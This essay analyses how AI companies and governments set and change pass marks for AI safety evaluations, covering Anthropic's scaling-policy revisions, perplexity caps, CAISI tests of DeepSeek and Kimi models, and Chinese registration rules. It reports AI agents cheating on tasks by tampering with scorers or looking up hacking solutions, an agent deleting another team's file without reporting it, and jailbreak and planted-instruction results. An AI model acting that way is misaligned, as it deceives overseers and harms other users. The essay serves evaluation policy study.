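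The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. A common example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

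This settles what the company is worried about before it has the model. But after it knows what the model can do, the company can still choose the steps, the novices, the time allowed and the size of difference that counts as dangerous.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, a commenter in a discussion under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* responded to the complaint that employees would now design and run the tests on the fly. The commenter said that the old policy had not specified any test in full detail either, and had not implied that Anthropic would design its tests before training a model. If that is right, the old policy had no fixed test for the rewrite to abandon.

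### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

A vague pass mark is less dangerous if the company has to treat doubtful results as fails. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". A model that had crossed a threshold needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and a further assessment to confirm that they were enough. Anthropic did not give a number for "sufficiently far", but it had to argue that the model was safely below the thresholds.

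Anthropic could not make that argument for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It had not established that the model could seriously help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Other companies tightened their safeguards that year for similar reasons. A company that only wanted its models to pass could have called the results inconclusive and carried on as before, so the decision is decent evidence that Anthropic's evaluation process could produce a result the company did not want.

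About a week before the release, however, Anthropic changed what ASL-3 required. The standard includes security against model theft, but excludes some attackers as too difficult to stop. According to Anthropic's public changelog, the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly. The new version excluded a wider group of insiders.

Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it first had to meet it, when it knew both how good its security was and which model the requirement would apply to. One could defend the change as a clarification, since "explicitly" suggests that Anthropic had never clearly promised to stop the others. An outsider can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version, but Anthropic could settle this by publishing an assessment of its security against both versions.

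### From conditions to recommendations

Anthropic had also changed its policy on 31 March 2025, when it set separate levels for two abilities it had previously grouped under AI research and development. One level was for fully automating entry-level AI research, and the other was for causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic said it did this to clarify which abilities would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. It also added a threshold for substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and promised to re-evaluate its thresholds.

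A developer can split a threshold without weakening it. A model that can do a junior researcher's job is less worrying than one that dramatically speeds up the whole field, and treating them alike would mean too many precautions for the first or too few for the second. The split would be suspicious if a model had just reached the combined threshold and the change allowed lighter safeguards for it, so the dates of test results matter as much as the dates of policy changes.

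The third version of the policy, in February 2026, went further. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to keep what worked and be more open about its decisions. The older text listed conditions under which "we may deploy or store a model", but the newer *Responsible Scaling Policy* puts capability thresholds in a table under the heading "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety".

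A company makes a weaker commitment when it recommends a practice to the industry than when it makes that practice a condition of its own releases, because it can sincerely recommend something that it does not do alone. GovAI, a research organisation, defended the change on balance. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies reacted. I think the drawback is that outsiders now have fewer definite rules that they could show Anthropic has broken.

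### Weak tests and tests that became too easy

Outsiders have also questioned whether companies' published results support their conclusions. In 2024, the blog post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticised the access that the UK government's testers apparently had to that model before its release. Anthropic had its own techniques for getting answers that the model would normally refuse to give, and the blogger inferred that it had not shared them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn down its safety filters. Testers with shallow access might miss dangerous behaviour that users with more time and better methods later found. The restricted access would make the test easy to pass even if neither the developer nor the tester chose easy questions.

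Tests can also stop working because models improve. Cybench is a collection of hacking exercises on which a high score is a warning sign. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) says that Anthropic described Cybench as "saturated" in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, after the model passed nearly every exercise. Kouremetis complains that Anthropic did not check whether the model had cheated.

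Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs.

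If Anthropic's model did cheat, the near-perfect score overstated its hacking skill, and accepting the score erred on the side of caution. The larger risk comes after a company sets a saturated test aside. It must then choose a harder test or rely on its own staff's judgement, knowing that the old test has just failed to show that the model is safe. The pass mark may become less definite as models become more dangerous.

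This problem is getting worse. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned some time ago that capability evaluations were not on track for the role governments and companies expected them to play. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

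### Perplexity as a common limit

If companies can't rely on benchmarks that keep losing their usefulness, they might agree on a simpler measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

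OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is about right if the companies wait until they reach each limit to decide which safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if they fix the limits in advance.

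A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

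Using a large body of text as the test is appealing because it leaves a company little room to pick flattering questions. But a lower loss means a stronger model, so a company that wants to stay within the limit has a reason to make its model look weaker.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows text prediction. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the first objection, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general index of ability.

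| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Vladimir Ivanov found a similar pattern in models whose weights anyone can download, reported in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. At a fixed perplexity, their abilities still grew about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies too, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would, particularly once companies had put all their effort into other methods.

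*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how a developer could game a limit on how low a model's perplexity may go. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it meets any such limit. An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler version would be harder to catch. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.69, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to some tokens that make up 1% of the text. Each of those tokens then has a loss of about 13.8 instead of 0.69, which raises the reported average loss to about 0.82.

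Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If one company's model has a loss of 0.90 per token, an equally good model that splits the same text into 30% more tokens has a loss of 0.69. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a text fairly easily.

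They support a limit despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies have kept to it. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming and amend the rule. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly when someone lifted or broke the limit.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. The auditors are the most valuable part, because the company being tested can also be the examiner under Kaplan's preferred index. The notes titled *Epoch AI* describe Anthropic's version as drawing on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores as not directly comparable with the public index. OpenAI and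 Anthropic had both seen their own numbers before they recommended a measure. That doesn't make either recommendation wrong, but neither company should run the test.

### The same 25 scenarios for every model

Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its results, in December 2026. The company says there that its researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. It keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

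One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

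Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer free to choose its own scenarios could have hidden much of that gap. If Gemini 3.8 Flash had attempted each of the 25 scenarios once, it would have avoided cheating in about nine, and Google could have published only those results. Giving every model the same scenarios and publishing the average prevents this.

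Because the models all took the same test, comparisons between them are much more reliable than the rates themselves. Gray Swan presumably wrote scenarios that tempt models to cheat, so 62.8% is not an estimate of how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in normal use. As with the very short safety tests, an average can also hide one serious weakness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, which might mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario or that it cheats nearly every time in one scenario out of 25.

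Gray Swan has interests too, because it benefits when customers believe that models differ and that testing is worth paying for. Readers would reasonably want to know which developers are its clients. Its coverage is also uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so a fair comparison has to use the tests run on both models. These problems are smaller than those created by letting each developer choose its own tests.

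### Registering the test and the pass mark

Developers can get some of the same protection for their own tests by registering them. Before anyone runs the final model, the developer files a dated plan with an outsider. The plan lists the tests, the prompts, the number of attempts, the pass mark, and when the developer may discard a run. The developer then has to report every registered test, including those that went badly.

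In the earlier example, a company that published its best result out of ten raised belief that its model was safe from 50% to 53%. Suppose it had instead registered all ten tests and promised to call the model safe only if it passed at least seven. A safe model would meet that standard 98.7% of the time and an unsafe one less than once in a thousand, so meeting it would raise the belief to 99.9%. The tests are the same in both cases, but here the company can't choose among them afterwards.

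Registration does not guarantee that a test is relevant, and a company that already knows its model well can register tests it expects the model to pass. An outsider should choose some of the tests, or the company should register its plan before training ends. The company should also register how hard its testers will try to bring out dangerous abilities, because testers who make little effort will find few of them.

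### Secret questions and the reusable holdout

Many testers keep some questions secret and use them only for the final score, but the questions become less secret each time someone sees a score and adjusts the model. Suppose an engineer can submit answers to 1,000 hidden true-or-false questions and see only the total score. She submits 100 sets of answers chosen by coin toss, reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. The combined answers will score about 60%, though she knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on new questions. A single set of coin tosses would score that high less than once in a billion attempts.

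Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The developer works freely with one set of questions, while a program keeps a second set, the holdout, hidden. When the developer tests a version, the program compares the version's scores on the two sets. If the scores agree to within a small margin, it returns the working-set score, which the developer could already have calculated. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added. It also varies the margin slightly at random, so that the developer can't learn much from which score it returns.

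The developer therefore learns about the hidden questions mainly when the working set has misled her. Each correction uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out she needs new hidden questions. A developer who does not overfit can query the holdout a great many times before then, so it lasts far longer than an ordinary secret set.

An outside body should run the program for AI safety tests, because a developer who can read the holdout directly can bypass it. The method also protects only against fitting a model to particular questions. If neither set contains questions about fraud, the model's scores on the two will match even if it is dangerous in that area.

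### When a late change is right

A company that could never change a test after seeing results couldn't correct its mistakes. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. They were right to stop using the benchmark to compare their best models. Testers should also change a test when they discover that it was impossible, that models had found the answers online, or that it missed a danger they now know about.

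The log of changes that NAAIMES recommends would be more useful if it also recorded the date of each change and what the company knew by then. Who approves the changes also matters. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that oversees the company (*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). This is better than letting the team whose model is awaiting release decide, but everyone involved is still part of the company or its governance.

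A late rule change deserves most trust when it makes passing harder, because the company is acting against its own interest. When a change makes passing easier, the company should publish the result under both the old and new rules, and rescore earlier models under the new rule. If the change can wait, the company should apply the old rule to the current model and the new rule to the next model.

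These precautions matter even when a change to a test is plainly justified. For example, an auditor should discount a pass on a hacking test if the model looked up the solution, because the model has not shown that it can hack. But discounting such passes cut the average score by more than a third in Kouremetis's experiment, and a company that wants to show its model is harmless would welcome that fall. The people who decide which passes to discount should therefore not know how close the model is to the pass mark.

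## Governments as examiners of AI systems

A government that tests an AI model may want it to fail, particularly if the model comes from a rival country. In this respect, governments resemble the Australian department that ran the dictation test more than AI companies do. The damage this motive can do depends on whether officials can choose the test after seeing the model.

### American tests of Chinese models

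The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published tests of Chinese models since 2025. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so politicians had decided which models to test before anyone wrote the questions. For its first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

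NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

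Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". But CAISI cautioned, according to MeriTalk, that including a model did not imply it was superior to any other, and that CAISI's measurements had known limitations.

The software developer Hartford called CAISI's report a "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complained that nobody could reproduce the private benchmarks, and that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models or tested American models for American bias.

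He was wrong about the open models, because CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download. His complaint about private benchmarks is fair, but if CAISI had published the questions, DeepSeek and its competitors could have trained on them. An independent body could keep the questions private and use them to test both sides' models.

The complaint about bias is the strongest. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models did. Every model took this test, but CAISI chose the test's subject knowing which models came from China. Suppose each country's models repeat 20% of their own government's misleading claims and 5% of the other government's. Chinese models would then repeat four times as many claims as American models on an American test of Chinese claims, and a Chinese test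 of American claims would show the reverse. CAISI's result is good evidence that DeepSeek's models repeat more Chinese propaganda, but it is no evidence of which models repeat more propaganda overall.

### DeepSeek V4 and a suite chosen in advance

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) concludes that the model lagged about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had implied about two months. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models it matched according to DeepSeek's figures.

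| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
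| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% |

On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek averages 90.6% and Opus 88.8%. On the other four, DeepSeek averages 49% and Opus 62%. An examiner who could drop benchmarks after seeing these scores could have put either model ahead.

CAISI responded to this kind of suspicion in its report, saying that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and had not selected benchmarks based on results. It gave each of the five subjects equal weight and combined the scores with the one-parameter model that the nursing exam's designers also use. Opus scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high.

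If CAISI did commit in advance, it could not have dropped subjects in this way. But it already knew from its 2025 tests that DeepSeek's models had been furthest behind in software and hacking, and those subjects make up two-fifths of the overall score. Any government also has good reason to care about them, so choosing them is easy to defend. A dated public list of the benchmarks, filed before the model's release, would let outsiders check the commitment.

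CAISI was less careful with one of the report's charts, which places the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported beside those from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lagged. CAISI chose the second group by result, which exaggerates the contrast, although it also published the full scores.

CAISI ran the tests fairly, as far as an outsider can judge. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set up the model correctly. It also reported that the Chinese model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency that wanted only to discredit DeepSeek would probably have left out.

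The way CAISI picked GPT-5.4 mini still affects what the comparison shows. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule would exclude a model that costs three times as much per token but needs a quarter as many tokens, even though that model would be cheaper to use. Readers can see this problem because CAISI published the rule.

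### Low scores and high scores

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They based Kimi K3's overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

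On that benchmark, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best two American models managed six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%.

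The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do. This was sensible for comparing skill, but the public versions have those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The skill ranking therefore doesn't show which product would help a criminal more.

A government can also use almost any hacking score against a foreign model. Officials can call a model with a low score inferior, as Lutnick did with DeepSeek, and one with a high score a threat to national security. Either claim may be true, but if officials would condemn the model whatever it scored, their condemnation itself is not evidence about the model. They can avoid this by stating before the test what they want to decide and which result would count in the model's favour.

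### Who controls the American examiner

Government testers can lose their independence even if their methods are sound. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report to it informally. Critics worried that someone might alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring more money to the centre, whose $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

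The same report's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research seems too strong. The agency's list of releases on NIST's website includes the July assessment of Kimi K3 and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But if the centre publishes results on Chinese models and withholds results on new American ones, the public will get a distorted picture even if every published figure is right.

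More of the testing may become secret. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skills and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible.

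Secrecy is useful because a published hacking test could help attackers or end up in training data. But officials who set the threshold in private, after testing the leading models, could place it just above a favoured company's model and just below a rival's. They could guard against suspicion of such favouritism by lodging the threshold with a court or a congressional committee before they test a new model. The committee could read it without publishing it.

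### China's question banks

China makes companies test many generative AI services and register them before offering them to the public. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets numerical pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample of each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

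The limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The test also separates fairly similar models. With 300 questions that should be refused, a model whose true refusal rate is 97% has about a 98% chance of passing, while one whose true rate is 93% has about a 10% chance.

The company writes its own question bank, so it is the examiner for this part of the process. Local regulators then run their own tests, in which officials have more freedom. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, adjusted the model, and passed months later.

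An official with this discretion could produce any result they wanted. A model that answers 97% of 2,000 questions acceptably still gets 60 wrong, and an official who knew which ones could ask only those. There is little sign that officials routinely do this. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, whereas Australian officers passed nobody in the dictation test for about half a century. The Hangzhou company could also improve its chances by changing its model, but a traveller could not improve theirs by learning another language. But the count of registered services leaves out companies that failed or never applied, so it doesn't show how strict the regulator's test is.

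A pass is also evidence of safety only as the examiner defines it. The Chinese standard's list of risks begins with threats to state power and the socialist system, while CAISI treats agreement with the Communist Party line as a fault. In a later evaluation, NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. An answer that helps a model get registered in China could therefore count against it in an American report. Both governments could measure that answer accurately and still disagree about whether it is a fault.

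### Doctors, auditors and computing thresholds

Officials have less room to tailor requirements to a particular AI system when they set them in advance. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors review the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample.

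This test is highly relevant because the doctors are checking prescriptions for real patients, but its first stage is short. Suppose a bad system makes a serious mistake for one patient in 100, a good one does so for one in 1,000, and doctors spot every mistake.

| Patients reviewed without a serious mistake | Chance with the bad system | Chance with the good system | Belief that the system is good, starting from 50% |
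|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 71% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 98.9% |

The later reviews therefore matter much more than the first 100 approvals. Regulators would also have to decide, before counting the mistakes, how many would stop the system from moving to the next stage. Otherwise they would be setting the pass mark after seeing the results, even though they had fixed the test's length in advance.

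Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditors only check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan can pass easily, and the audit will have the same limits as the Australian courts' review of how officers read out a dictation. If the state sets the criteria, it can require better tests, but it should publish them before it knows which companies would fail.

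Some lawmakers would rather decide which models to examine by the computing power used to train them. A US Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Biometric Update, the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could approve it. An official could not lower the threshold alone to catch a company he disliked. But if developers learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, many dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and Congress might be slow to respond.

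The proposal's text on Congress.wiki also calls for independent assessments and "blind model evaluations" where feasible. If testers don't know who made a model, they can't easily favour its maker. Blinding would help when grading answers or judging whether an attack succeeded. It would not correct a biased choice of questions made earlier, and a model's answers may reveal its maker.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate other models using criteria listed in the Act, and it can evaluate models itself to investigate such risks. These powers let it respond to dangers that a count of operations would miss, but they also give officials a choice they can make after seeing the model.

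The White House has instead leaned towards letting AI developers write their own safety and security standards. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence may let leading developers set up an organisation to do this. That would reduce the risk that officials tailor a test to exclude someone, but the companies would have the same freedom to set pass marks that they already have in their own policies.

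### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to openly ban some AI systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

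The bill would also ban building, funding or possessing a system with at least one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, each called a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Another is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

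Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models could get around restrictions to hack into computers and could automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the sponsors' own list. Reason adds that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

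The objection is convincing as a reading of the bill. The trait about deception is especially broad, since a chatbot that can bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive people. The bill is also a weak filter because a system needs only one of the six traits to break the law. If a harmless system has a 20% chance of showing each trait and a dangerous one has an 80% chance, and the traits are independent, 74% of harmless systems and nearly all dangerous ones would break the law. If a system had a 50% chance of being dangerous, finding that it had broken the law would raise that chance to only 58%.

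Sanders and Casar could reasonably reply that some traits are dangerous enough on their own. A system that helps people make biological weapons is unacceptable even if it lacks the other five. They could also say that they mean to stop the most advanced existing systems. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and a law this broad would leave prosecutors to decide which of many illegal systems to pursue. The officers who gave the dictation test had a similar power when they decided whom to test. Requiring a stated level of performance for each trait would reduce the prosecutors' power.

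Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Its drafters would still have to define how much help from AI is too much. According to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Congress should use the law itself to settle questions such as whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

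### An open ban or a test

Chris Watson wanted Australia's 1901 immigration law to name the people it would exclude, but the government preferred a language test because Britain might have vetoed an open ban. A government that distrusts Chinese AI faces a similar choice. It can ban Chinese models openly, or it can ban any model that fails a safety test and choose a test that Chinese models are likely to fail.

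If a government objects to a model because of its origin and says so openly, voters can see what their government is doing, and companies can argue against the actual reason. Lawmakers can also be honest about their uncertainty. For example, officials may have found nothing wrong with a developer's current model but fear that a hostile government could put pressure on the developer. If they instead announce that the model failed a safety test, hospitals and foreign governments may believe them and misjudge which systems are safe.

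The usual argument for using a test instead of an open ban is that a ban may provoke retaliation, while a test lets both governments save face. The Australian experience suggests that this does not work well for long, because Japan understood the purpose of the dictation test and protested anyway. A rigged safety test would also make it easier for a developer to dismiss a sound one. Hartford could attack CAISI's whole report as politics partly because Lutnick had presented it as a national victory.

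A test is much easier to justify when the objection is to what a system can do. A ban based on origin would exclude a safe Chinese model and admit a dangerous American one. A genuine test can tell them apart, and a developer that fixes the fault can apply again. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. That argument is strongest for systems so dangerous that even testing them is unsafe, since a test can't protect anyone if the system escapes during it.

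Even an open ban on superintelligence needs a test, because someone has to decide which systems qualify. The phrase "a broad range of tasks" lets an examiner choose both the tasks and the people to compare the system with. That choice can matter a lot, as in the DeepSeek scores, where one model did better at mathematics and the other at hacking. Lawmakers who want a ban should therefore set the tasks themselves, or name a body to choose them and require it to do so before it sees a particular company's results.

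If a government wants to exclude an AI system regardless of what the system can do, it should say so in law. If it is willing to admit the system as long as the system is safe, it should use a test that the system could pass and give the same test to its own country's models.

### Candidates with no claim to enter

The comparison with immigration fails in an important respect, because a person has a claim to fair treatment at a border and an AI model has no comparable claim to enter a market. Egon Kisch faced prison because of a test in Scottish Gaelic, and Yeung Cheuk went to prison after one in Estonian. A false finding about a model can still harm its developer and users, by ruining a business or taking a cheap tool away from people who need it. But a government can fairly put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas putting it on a traveller would be cruel.

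Mistaken passes are also more dangerous with AI models. If Australia wrongly admitted someone, it could usually find and deport that person later. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 only four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights.

If a mistaken pass does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken fail, a government should exclude any model it thinks has more than about a 5% chance of being unsafe, even though most of the models it excludes near that threshold will be safe. A model that starts at even odds of being safe would need to pass a test with an evidence ratio of at least 20. This can justify strict tests that fail many good systems, but not an empty test with a ratio of 1, because the government would have excluded the model without it.
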